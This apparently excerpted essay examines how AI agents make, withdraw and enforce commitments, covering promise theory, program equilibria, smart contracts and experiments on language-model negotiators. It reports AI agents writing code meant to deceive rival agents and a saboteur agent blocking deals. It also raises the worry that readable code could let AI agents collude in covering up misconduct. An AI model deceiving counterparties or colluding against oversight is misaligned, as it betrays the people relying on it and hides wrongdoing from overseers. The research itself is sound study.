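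In around 90% of Gemini's failed games in the main set, and up to 48% of Grok's, a hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting down a deal that was good enough for every honest party. The agents' private reasoning suggests that the hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was but hardly ever noticed (0.8% of cases) that the saboteur's "no" made the bargainer's own vote decisive.

Picking out one saboteur among five is a different task from estimating how likely S is to deliver. Both models date from 2025, and Sarker and colleagues concentrated on them partly because the other reasoning models they tried already agreed more than 94% of the time. The size of the gap may therefore mean little for the strongest current agents. But the gap still suggests that B's principal should give B a rule for acting on its trust score, such as the break-even test, as well as the score.

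### Where a claim comes from

Even a good estimate by B does not show that S has an obligation to B. Philosophers disagree about whether B's reliance helps to create one. Their theories are about people, and the works discussed here do not extend them to software, so it is safest to read S and B from here on as the companies behind the two agents.

T. M. Scanlon derives the duty to keep a promise from broader duties about the expectations we create in others. His Principle M (quoted in full in Lee's *Scanlon's Principle M*, 2010) forbids a kind of manipulation. Under it, a supplier may not get a buyer to turn away another supplier by promising machines it doesn't intend to provide, if it can foresee that the buyer will lose significantly. Principle D requires the supplier to take due care not to raise false expectations, and Principle L requires it to prevent the losses that such expectations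 would cause. These principles allow the supplier to either warn the buyer or compensate it, according to *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a Pomona College course handout. Foreseeability also matters in American law, which protects only reliance that the promisor foresaw or should have foreseen, according to Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*.

Principle F, on fidelity, is stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) gives its conditions. S must voluntarily and intentionally lead B to expect that S will provide the machines unless B consents otherwise. S must know that B wants this assurance, act in order to give it, and have good reason to think it has succeeded. Both sides must know all this about each other. If these conditions are met, S is obliged to provide the machines unless B consents otherwise or S has some special justification for not doing so.

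Principle F can apply even if B has not acted on A's assurance. In Scanlon's example, a man with a guilty secret asks you to promise not to tell it. He would have done nothing differently without your promise, so he has not relied on it in any practical sense, yet you would wrong him by telling.

Joseph Raz holds a rival view that doesn't require even B's expectation. He thinks a promisor takes on an obligation simply by communicating the intention to do so, in the right circumstances. Ronquist quotes this as the "Obligation Conception" in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*. Raz values this power because it lets people cooperate and depend on each other. David Owens thinks people often want authority over other people's actions for its own sake, and that promises provide it. Shiffrin also objects to requiring the promisee's belief, and ties the power to promise to how equals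 conduct close relationships. Raz's reasons seem to best fit two companies trading computing time, which presumably have little interest in intimacy or in authority for its own sake.

The dispute matters most for promisors that nobody trusts. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that his friends no longer expect him to keep the next one. If the obligation comes from the expectation, he seems to have no obligation to keep it. In trade, this would be perverse, because a supplier could reduce what it owes by ruining its own reputation. In *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, Encarnacion (2024) similarly objects that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises, and offers a revised version of the theory. On Raz's view, the profligate pal is still bound by his promise. Likewise, B would have a claim against an untrustworthy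 supplier, even though relying on it would be unwise.

Critics have also charged Scanlon with arguing in a circle. On his account, S must deliver because B expects it to, and B expects it to because S must deliver. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen 2011) sets out Scanlon's reply. Misleading people about one's present intentions is wrong even when one has promised nothing. By saying "I promise", S shows that it takes this wrong seriously, which gives B a reason to think that S intends to deliver. B's expectation can start from that reason instead of from an obligation to deliver. However, the reply seems to establish only what S intends when it promises on Monday, and B needs to know whether S will deliver on Friday.

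Principle F may also be too broad. In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) imagines Jacob, a student whose father fears that he will join the army. Jacob reassures him by listing his reasons not to: he opposes the war, his shins hurt, and he has plans with a new girlfriend. Later the relationship ends, he finds boots that protect his legs, and he changes his mind about the war. Jacob seems to have met every condition of Principle F, but Lewinsohn argues that he does not owe it to his father to stay out of the army, though he would if he had promised to.

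A defender of Scanlon could say that Jacob only led his father to expect that he would not enlist unless his reasons changed. Lewinsohn replies that the same would be true of a promise, which also gives grounds for belief only on the assumption that the promisor will keep it. If that is right, B should listen carefully to how S reassures it. "Friday is our quietest day and the machines are always free" may be excellent evidence that B will get its computing time, but it does not commit S to providing it.

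### Is a timely warning enough?

Suppose S makes a plain promise to B and withdraws it on Wednesday morning, early enough for B to end the week no worse off than if S had never promised. S has then done all that Principle L requires. S also hasn't wronged B on Judith Thomson's view, which treats a promise as an invitation to rely and holds that the promisee is wronged only if they actually suffer a loss.

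Under Principle F, S has still done wrong, unless it has a special justification. B is $250 short of what it would have had, but Scanlon's argument doesn't depend on the money. He thinks people who are promised something mainly want it to happen, and peace of mind comes second. In Thomsen's example, a mother has her son promise to look after his younger brother on a trip abroad. She wants somebody to look after the boy, and prompt notice that nobody will is a poor substitute. Raz, too, holds that only B can release S, so a warning may make the breach less serious, but S is still obligated.

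Scanlon has a good answer to the complaint that this is too hard on promisors. Anyone who wants to keep their options open can say, "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." That is a very small burden on the speaker compared with what the listener stands to lose by not knowing.

S could be more precise and promise the machines "unless I tell you otherwise by Wednesday". Withdrawing on Wednesday morning would then be within the terms of the promise, and B would have no grounds for complaint under any of these accounts. B's claim is weaker than it would be under an unconditional promise, but B may have a better reason to rely. If S has a 40% chance of delivering and dependably gives notice by Wednesday when it won't, B makes $100 on average. If another supplier promises unconditionally and is just as likely to deliver, but withdraws only on Friday, B loses $50 on average unless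 it can make that supplier pay.

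## Can a commitment be made impossible to withdraw?

B would have less to estimate if S could not withdraw at all. Software agents can try to make withdrawal impossible by showing each other the code that will make the decision, which people can't do. If B reads S's program and sees that it will hand over the machines on Friday, B hardly needs S's announcement.

Game theorists have studied this idea since the 1980s, and it works well in theory. In practice, it works only if B reads the code correctly and the same code is still running on Friday.

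### Programs that read each other

So far, S has delivered first and B has paid afterwards. Suppose instead that they act at the same moment, and neither sees what the other is doing. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, in points:

| | B keeps its word | B breaks its word |
|---|---|---|
| S keeps its word | 3 each | S gets 0, B gets 4 |
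| S breaks its word | S gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Like Susan and Roberto's joint project, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides break their commitments and get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

Now suppose that each company submits a program to act for it. The programs receive each other's source code and then decide whether to keep or break, and the companies cannot step in. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither company could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, using a program that follows one rule:

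*If the other program is identical to this one, keep. Otherwise, break.*

If both companies submit this program, the two copies match and each company gets 3 points. If B's company submits anything else, S's program detects the mismatch and breaks the deal. B's company then gets 1 point if its own program also breaks the deal and 0 if it keeps it, so it loses at least 2 points by switching. The same is true for S's company, so neither gains by deviating, even though they meet only once and no court or concern for reputation enforces the deal.

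Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Programs of this kind can support any outcome that the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold it to. In this game, that minimum is 1 point. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. For example, B's program could always keep while S's keeps two times in three, so that S averages 3.33 points and B averages 2. B's company still has no reason to switch, because any other program would earn it at most 1.

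Tennenholtz's program is limited because it recognises only exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would stop cooperating if a comment were added to one of them, even though comments don't affect what a program does. A company could list the programs it trusts, but someone would have to compile that list in advance. A supplier's software and a buyer's software also do different jobs, so they would rarely be identical.

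### Trusting a program that isn't a copy

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a program, FairBot, that tests what the other program does instead of how its code is written. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep its word to FairBot. It keeps its own word if it finds one and breaks it otherwise. As long as FairBot's logic is sound, no opponent can exploit it.

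It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot, since each needs to prove something about a program that is waiting to prove something about it. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots keep.
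2. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other keeps. Both will then keep, which makes P true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code alone, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both searches succeed, and both programs keep.

This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages. A computer cannot complete an unlimited search for proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that searching for proofs up to a large enough maximum length gives the same result.

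FairBot also keeps its word to a program that always keeps its own, although breaking it would earn 4 points instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. Their improved program, PrudentBot, keeps its word only if it can also prove that the other program would break its word to one that always breaks. This makes sense for winning points, but it is an unattractive model for commitments between companies, since PrudentBot would cheat a supplier because that supplier keeps its word unconditionally.

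Proofs also require code that somebody can reason about. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Running the network is much easier. S's program could run B's program and copy its choice, but if B's program did the same with S's, neither would ever finish. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this loop with a program that, with probability ε, keeps its commitment without looking at the other program. The rest of the time, it runs the other program and copies its choice.

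When two of these programs simulate each other, each layer of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 0.1, there are ten layers on average, and the chance of more than 50 is about 0.5%. The innermost program keeps its commitment and every layer above copies it, so both programs keep their commitments.

The chance ε cannot be too high. If B's company submits a program that always breaks, S's program will keep with probability ε and break otherwise, so B will average

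4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε

B earns 3 points by keeping its commitment, so it gains nothing by breaking it as long as ε is at most 2/3. With a lower ε, cheats earn less, but more computing is needed.

Simulation is harder with three or more agents. If every program usually simulates two others, new simulations start faster than old ones finish. Agents also have trouble knowing whom to punish, because one that sees another break its word in a simulation can't tell whether that agent did so first or was punishing a third agent. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which the programs use to coordinate how deep the simulations go. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

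S and B could choose different methods. Oesterheld shows that programs based on proofs and programs based on simulation cooperate with each other, although PrudentBot has to tolerate the small chance that a simulating program will cooperate with a defector. Tennenholtz's program defects against all of them.

Exchanging source code is one way to make a commitment depend on the other side's commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general treatment by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet from 2010. If S binds itself unconditionally to keep, B can break and get 4 points. But if S binds itself to keep only if B makes a matching commitment, and to break otherwise, B gets 3 points by matching and at most 1 by refusing. Mutual cooperation is then stable, even though either player may decline to commit and play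 the ordinary game. So in a prisoner's dilemma, S's commitment has to be conditional as well as impossible to withdraw to secure B's cooperation.

### The program that B read and the program that runs

Suppose S's company publishes its program on Monday, B reads it, and B takes on its client. If the company can replace the program on Thursday, B has gained very little. Replacing it removes the program that would have delivered the machines, even though S never sent B a message and so has not withdrawn anything in the usual sense.

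*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which each player can swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. It proves that, leaving aside programs that players choose at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game without programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both sides break. B's skill at reading code doesn't help if S can make a change that B can't see.

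Testing S's program without reading it has a similar weakness. If B knows only how the program behaved in a set of tests, S can make it behave differently in any situation the tests didn't cover. Testing therefore works only if S can't tell a test from a real order.

In practice, B is likely to have only partial information. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each program was given the probability that it was facing each of the eight, and kept if the total probability of the opponents it would trust was high enough. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. They then let more successful programs become more common over time.

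Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency about the programs' behavior increased. When programs required 80% confidence, both sides broke their commitments in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium appeared in which both always kept them, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14, and those that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact numbers are a poor guide to real agents, which do not come from a known list of eight programs. The single sharp threshold also depends on how the researchers treat an unsolved question about the length of proofs. But the general pattern suggests that B may not need to see all of S's code, provided that what B sees actually restricts what S can do.

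B should still be careful about giving S the benefit of the doubt. Duclaux and colleagues also showed what happens when a program that breaks unless it can prove that the other will keep meets one that keeps unless it can prove that the other will break. The first program breaks and the second keeps, so the second gets the worst payoff. S's code may still contain a trick even if B looks for one and doesn't find it.

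They worry that AI agents might cooperate when people don't want them to, for example when one agent is supposed to report another's misconduct. The transparency that lets S bind itself to B would also help two agents bind themselves to a cover-up.

### An exit that B can read

A program that S cannot change may still let S withdraw, if it contains a suitable clause. Suppose S's program follows these rules:

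1. If B releases S, stop.
2. If S's company asks to withdraw before the end of Wednesday, tell B immediately and stop.
3. Otherwise, hand over the machines on Friday if B's program will pay for them.

This is a stronger form of the promise "unless I tell you otherwise by Wednesday". B can see that S's company cannot withdraw on Thursday, whereas with an ordinary promise B would have to trust S to keep to the deadline. Another rule could charge S for leaving.

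The exit should depend on something B can check, such as a deadline. A rule that lets S withdraw "if its costs rise too far" would give S considerable freedom, because B can't see S's costs. No rule prevents accidents, either. If the machines lose power on Friday, B will have no computing time even if S's program issues all the right instructions.

### Language models as readers of code

Until recently, experts wrote most programs of this kind by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write them. They gave models the code for 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

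The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they also replaced the other names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate with programs that use randomness, which is a problem for Oesterheld's method because it depends on randomness. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, if B misread one in eight suppliers' programs, it would rely on some promises that the code did not contain.

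The researchers then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. The agents played ten matches in a row. Between matches, they could see the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Some were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

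The deceptive agents wrote programs containing code meant to mislead any opponent that read it, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, but mainly by rewriting their programs in light of earlier matches. This looks more like ordinary reputation than binding commitment, since each program bound its author for only one match.

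Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate which types of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over, so although readable code makes cooperation possible, it does not guarantee it.

These agents wrote short Python programs that then made the moves. If S is a language model, its code may do little more than pass messages to a neural network, which makes the decision. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such networks as opaque to other agents and proposes replacing them with readable programs. For S, this would mean that the model negotiates but a short program, which the model can't override, releases the machines.

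### Contracts that carry themselves out

Agents can also bind themselves without reading each other's code if something else carries out their agreement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this using a test called CT-Bench. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, and each starts with chips of only one colour. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of the same colour. An agent gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

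In the main version, an agent can promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises. The six models failed to honour 32% of them on average, either because they chose not to pay or because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 1% and Qwen3-30B on 94%, although a model of that name had been the most reliable in Shi and colleagues' first set of games.

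Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into structured data, both agents approved it, and the game automatically transferred the chips whenever a covered move came up. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary English, and the judge reread the whole negotiation on every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. If it did, the game transferred the chips in the same way.

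Contracts that ran as code raised the two agents' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. When each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a contract that a judge interpreted.

The judge's contracts and the coded contracts each covered about 2.6 squares per game. That was usually too few for both agents to finish, so they still had to make further deals. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game under coded contracts but only 1.4 under the judge's. The models apparently treated the judge's English contracts as if they settled more than they did. Since the game enforced both kinds, the difference seems to come from how clearly the agents understood what they had agreed to.

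Coded contracts mostly helped weaker agents. When one agent could reach the goal alone and the other could not, the dependent agent's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger agent's did not change significantly. A stronger agent may therefore have no reason to sign.

An agent could still default under the coded contract. If it had already spent the chip it owed, the game had nothing to transfer and cut its score to zero. The evidence is limited because the models are fairly old, each played only against a copy of itself, and most played each board once. More importantly, nothing unexpected happens on the board after the agents sign. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that very precise contracts may do worse in volatile settings, where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

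Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler device on agents trained by trial and error. In each round, the agents propose actions, see all the proposals, and decide whether to commit. The proposals become binding if everyone commits; otherwise, the agents all act freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to refuse when the other side proposed to defect. Without a joint commitment, they learned never to cooperate.

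A second game shows the value of binding agents for longer. In each round, an agent can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. No deal for a single round benefits both, but if they take turns, each gains 1 point every two rounds. The agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several rounds at a time. S and B have a similar problem when one of them has to perform first. The agents in these experiments could not leave a plan once everyone had committed, so the results show the benefits of binding commitments but not their drawbacks when plans change.

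### Smart contracts and sealed hardware

Outside a laboratory game, S and B need another way to carry out their agreement. One option is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Many computers maintain the blockchain's records, so neither party can normally change the contract alone. B could lock its $500 in a contract that pays S on delivery. This would protect S from customers such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to withhold the last payment.

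Protecting B is harder. A blockchain can hold money but not S's machines, and it can't detect whether they arrived. Somebody has to report that, and the reporter may make a mistake or take a bribe. The contract will also carry out any programming errors it contains. Some smart contracts let their developers install new versions. If this one does, B should find out who can do so, because S can still withdraw if S's company has that power.

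Ordinary cryptography does even less. S can publish a scrambled version of its decision and reveal the original later, which proves that it didn't change the decision in the meantime. But S can refuse to reveal the decision, and nothing makes S act on it.

Special hardware can help with the problem of swapped programs. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that even its owner should not be able to read or tamper with. The hardware can give B cryptographic evidence of which program is running inside, through a process called remote attestation. Large models can also run this way, and the paper cites a performance loss of no more than 7% on one generation of Nvidia chips.

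Attackers have extracted secrets despite this protection, for example by measuring how long a processor takes to fetch data. An attacker who obtains the key that signs attestations can forge them. S's company can also switch the computer off. Attestation can assure B that if S's program is running on Friday, it is the one B read, but not that it will be running.

### The case against binding too tightly

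If S could not withdraw, it would have to refuse the rival's $2,000 even on Tuesday, when withdrawing would gain S $1,500 and cost B only $250. If the chance of such an offer is one in ten, being unable to withdraw costs S and B together an average of $125, a tenth of the $1,250 difference. A badly written program might even deliver the machines after B's client had cancelled the job and B no longer wanted them.

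Binding also doesn't improve a bad promise. Making ContractSim's unworkable contracts irrevocable would have left the suppliers just as unable to keep them.

Irrevocable commitments can also cause a problem before there is any deal. Suppose that running the machines costs S $300, and B would otherwise pay $750 elsewhere. Any price in between benefits both, and they have $450 to divide. If S irrevocably binds itself to accept no less than $740 and B finds out in time, B's best response is to pay $740 and save $10. But B could have bound itself first to pay no more than $310, so each side has a reason to commit before the other does. If both make these commitments before hearing from the other, there is no deal, and they lose the $450.

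The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the problem of commitment races. Hurrying makes the problem worse because an agent that commits early knows less. S might commit to $740 and then learn that B can buy the same time elsewhere for $700. An agent may even prefer not to read its messages, since a demand it hasn't seen can't influence it. Programs that read each other don't automatically avoid this problem. Tennenholtz's theorem allows both equal and lopsided outcomes, and if S's program accepts only a lopsided one while B's accepts only an equal one, both will break and get 1 point each.

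One response is to let agents bind themselves only by mutual agreement. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, S's demand for $740 would have no force until B accepted it, so S would gain nothing by committing first. A marketplace could adopt this rule for commitments made through it, but it could not easily stop S from binding itself elsewhere and then showing B that it had done so.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed another reply, called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" here because the companies only have to agree to make a clash less harmful, without agreeing on how their agents will bargain or who ought to win. For example, S and B could bargain as they would have anyway, but if their demands were incompatible, the companies would trade at $525. Each would then gain $225 instead of nothing.

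The fallback gives the agents a reason not to bargain "exactly as they would have done anyway". If S knows about it, S has little reason to demand less than $740, because that demand will get it $440 if B gives way and $225 if B doesn't. The agents therefore have to bargain as if a clash still meant no deal, and each company has to believe that the other's agent is doing so. A less generous fallback, such as trading a single hour of machine time, would tempt them less to make high demands but would also save less of the $450. Safe Pareto improvements can make commitment races less destructive, but they require a reliable way to bind the agents.

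The problem of changed circumstances has a simpler remedy. S's program could refuse any order to stop that comes from S's own company but obey one from B. If the rival then offered $2,000 on Tuesday, S could ask B for a release and offer it a share of the $1,500. B might demand most of the money, since only B could release S, but both would still have a strong reason to reach a deal. S's program would also need to be sure that the release came from B and that the sender had the authority to give it.

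## Who may cancel or release a commitment?

Commitment theorists and philosophers of promising broadly agree that a promisor can't release itself from a commitment. Only the promisee can, or someone authorised by the promisee or by the policy governing the commitment. The promisor can still cancel, but cancelling doesn't remove what it owes the promisee for backing out of a deal the promisee has accepted.

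Wei and colleagues call the power to release a particular commitment "standing". For a commitment c, they define the set of people who have it roughly as follows:

standing(c) = {the promisee} ∪ {anyone the promisee named to decide on c} ∪ {anyone the policy lets release c}

The sign ∪ means that belonging to any one of these groups is enough. Rank is not part of the definition. If an office assistant has promised Alice a meeting room, Alice's manager can't release the assistant from that promise merely by being her manager, but a junior colleague can if Alice has asked him to decide. The same colleague may have no authority over the assistant's next promise to Alice.

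In the running example, B has standing, and so does B's company, because B holds the claim on the company's behalf. The marketplace has standing if its rules give it that power. S's own company does not have standing, however much control it has over S.

A promisee can give up only what the promisor owes it. Suppose B tells S that it no longer wants the machines. B's message releases S from providing them, but it also cancels B's own commitment to pay $500 on delivery. Only S can release B from that commitment, and if S has already turned other customers away, it may want to hold B to the deal.

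There may be exceptions to the promisee's power to release the promisor. *Promises without release* (Pruss, 2015) gives the example of promising an employee that you will fire them if they are inexcusably late to one more meeting. The promise would be pointless if the employee could waive it, so either it isn't a real promise or some promises don't allow the promisee to release the promisor. A marketplace's promise to suspend any supplier after two missed deliveries is similar. But the ordinary rule may still hold here, because the marketplace arguably owes the suspension to its buyers, who could waive it.

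### Five messages about one promise

Suppose another buyer, R, wants the Friday slot that S has promised to B. R has an obvious interest in persuading S that B no longer needs it. How S should respond to a message depends on what it says and who sent it:

| Message to S | From B | From somebody without standing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct release: "Don't hold the machines for Friday" | Stop | Keep the promise |
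| Hint: "It looks as if Friday's job is off" | Stop, after asking if in doubt | Keep the promise |
| Second-hand report: "B told me it doesn't need the machines" | Does not arise | Ask B |
| Claim of impossibility: "The data centre is closed on Friday" | Check the claim | Check the claim |
| Reinstatement, after B has released S: "Go ahead after all" | Treat it as a new request | Do nothing |

Wei and colleagues count a hint from the promisee as a release. That is reasonable when the commitment is about a meeting room, but S should probably ask B what it meant, because misreading the hint could leave B $500 short on Friday.

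If R reports that B has cancelled, the report does not release anyone from the commitment. It is only evidence that B cancelled, and S can ask B whether it did.

R needs no standing to say that the data centre will be closed, because anyone can report a fact. S should check the claim before acting on it. If it is true, S should tell B at once that it can't deliver and explain why. B still hasn't released S from the commitment, so it remains open whether S owes B anything for the failure.

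Suppose B releases S from a commitment, and then B's client, who still wants the finished job, tells S to go ahead. The client can't reinstate the commitment, because it has a claim on B but none on S. Even B would have to ask for a new promise, since S may already have sold the slot to R. A shared office assistant, by contrast, would presumably take the task back on if the original promisee changed her mind.

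Simpler rules each fail in at least one case in the table. If S always obeyed the last speaker, R could get the machines just by speaking last. If S obeyed whoever ranked higher, it would take orders from managers who had no claim and ignore a junior colleague whom the promisee had put in charge.

### What language models do

Wei and colleagues tested six models on these cases in a simulated company chat. In each test, a shared assistant has promised an employee to do something once a condition is met, such as ordering twelve monitor arms when the supplier's quote arrives. The researchers wrote the promise so that every model started from the same one. Later, a message relevant to the promise comes from the employee, a colleague the employee has put in charge, another colleague, the employee's manager or a bot. After one or twenty further steps of unrelated chat, the condition is met, and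 the assistant must decide whether to act.

The researchers combined speakers and messages in fifteen ways, including one in which nobody cancels. They crossed these with eight tasks, three wordings, two delays, and a prompt with or without a policy on cancellations, for 1,440 episodes in total. They used two tasks for tuning and report results on the other six.

Under the policy, only the requester, or someone the requester has named, may cancel a request. A manager does not automatically have this authority. The assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester, and tell the requester if a named colleague cancels.

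An assistant can make two opposite mistakes. An override is carrying out a promise after someone with standing has released it. An unauthorised release is dropping a promise, without asking the promisee, on the word of someone without standing. An assistant that never dropped anything would make no unauthorised releases, and one that dropped everything would make no overrides, so a fair test has to measure both. Each cell below gives the rate without the policy and then with it:

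| Model | Overrides | Unauthorised releases | Episodes handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% | 32% → 44% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% → 43% | 19% → 5% | 36% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 25% | 61% → 56% | 25% → 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% | 29% → 49% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% | 35% → 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% | 50% → 81% |

Some promises counted as unauthorised releases were forgotten. Llama dropped 64% of promises that nobody had tried to cancel, so its 61% rate of unauthorised releases is weak evidence of whom it obeys. The count without the policy excludes the manager's messages, because a company with no rule might reasonably let managers cancel their staff's requests.

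Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma mostly made overrides. In the transcripts, a model acknowledges a cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday") and then books the room a few turns later. It lost track of the cancellation without ever disputing it.

Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever did this. Without the policy, when an ordinary colleague directly cancelled the promise, Qwen3.8 27B dropped it in 89% of episodes and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful with second-hand reports from colleagues, asking the promisee about 89% of them, but it asked about none of the manager's. With the policy, both models largely stopped dropping promises at the request of people who weren't entitled to cancel them.

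The policy had a bad side effect on GPT-6 Luna, whose overrides rose from 21% to 49%. Perhaps a paragraph about who may not cancel makes a model reluctant to drop anything, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Nearly every model usually let a colleague reinstate a commitment that the promisee had cancelled. Without the policy, five of the six acted on the colleague's word in at least two-thirds of episodes, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. Many of the others acted immediately, before the original condition had come true, so they let a bystander's message override both the promisee's decision and the terms of the promise. With the policy, Qwen3.8 27B's rate fell from 72% to 11%, but Gemma still acted on the colleague's word in 94% of episodes.

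The models also handled claims of impossibility poorly. When a claim was true, no model gave the full correct response (checking the claim, dropping the task and telling the promisee why) in more than 22% of episodes. The scores for false claims somewhat understate how well the larger models did, because these models often checked the claim and then asked the person who had made it. The script gave that person no reply, so the model waited and left the task undone.

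### Why the two errors need different remedies

To find out what the models were missing, Wei and colleagues took the policy away and supplied information piece by piece. They first added a sentence of principle: a promise belongs to the person it was made to, and only that person or someone they name can release it. In other runs they showed the assistant a record, after every message, of what it had promised and to whom. A fuller record also gave the promise's status and changed from "open" to "released" when someone with standing released it. These records came from the researchers, who knew the right answer. Finally, the assistant kept a ledger of its own. The table gives the share of released promises that each model carried out anyway:

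| Model | No help | Principle | Record of whom it owes | Record with status | Its own ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 67% | 72% | 63% | 24% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 46% | 74% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 31% | 47% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 33% | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4% | 6% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The principle barely reduced overrides, which makes sense if the model already accepts that the promisee may cancel but loses track of the fact that she has. Recording only whom the assistant owed increased overrides for Gemma, Llama and GPT-6 Luna, because the record still showed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it, and the models followed the record. Adding the commitment's status to the record sharply reduced overrides for every model except Llama, which responded little to any of the records.

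Different information reduced unauthorised releases. The principle cut them from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 28% to 7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The record of whom the assistant owed cut them further, to 10% and 0% respectively. These models could remember the conversation, but they needed to know who could release the commitment.

The ledger is the most useful part of the study because a deployed agent has no researcher to keep its records. The assistant had one tool to record each promise and who it was owed to, and another to change a promise's status to open, released, done or on hold and note who caused the change. It saw the ledger after each new message. The instructions did not include a rule about who may release a promise.

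With a ledger but no rule about who may cancel a commitment, overrides almost disappeared in four of the five models tested. But the models recorded cancellations by people without standing as valid releases in 42% to 85% of cases, and then acted on those records. After subtracting ordinary forgetting, unauthorised releases rose from 11% to 55% for Gemma and from 9% to 67% for Qwen3.5 9B.

Combining the ledger with the policy gave the best results for all five models. GPT-6 Luna handled 29% of episodes correctly with neither, 43% with the ledger alone, 49% with the policy alone and 83% with both. The other four models gained only 4 to 10 percentage points over the policy alone, and those gains could be due to chance. Qwen3.5 9B still got more than half of its episodes wrong with both.

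Stronger models may still need the rule. When the two smaller override-prone models reasoned before answering, Gemma's overrides fell from 53% to 9%, but its unauthorised releases without the policy rose from 11% to 46%, again net of forgetting. Both rates moved in the same directions for Qwen3.5 9B. Reasoning helped these models remember the last cancellation but not check whether the speaker had the authority to make it.

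S's ledger should therefore record what S owes B, who may release S, the current status, and who last changed it. An "on hold" status is useful because it lets S keep the machines reserved while it asks B about a doubtful message from R, instead of having to ignore the message or give up the slot.

These findings come from scripted, English-language office chats in which the promisees are people and only the promisee answers questions. Most runs used a single sample per episode. Perhaps more importantly, the assistant, unlike S, gained nothing by dropping a promise, and nobody in the chat was trying to cheat anyone. If R is offering $2,000, S stands to gain $1,500 by reading a vague message as a release. B would then want a rule that requires S to get B's explicit confirmation.

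### When a principal stops its own agent

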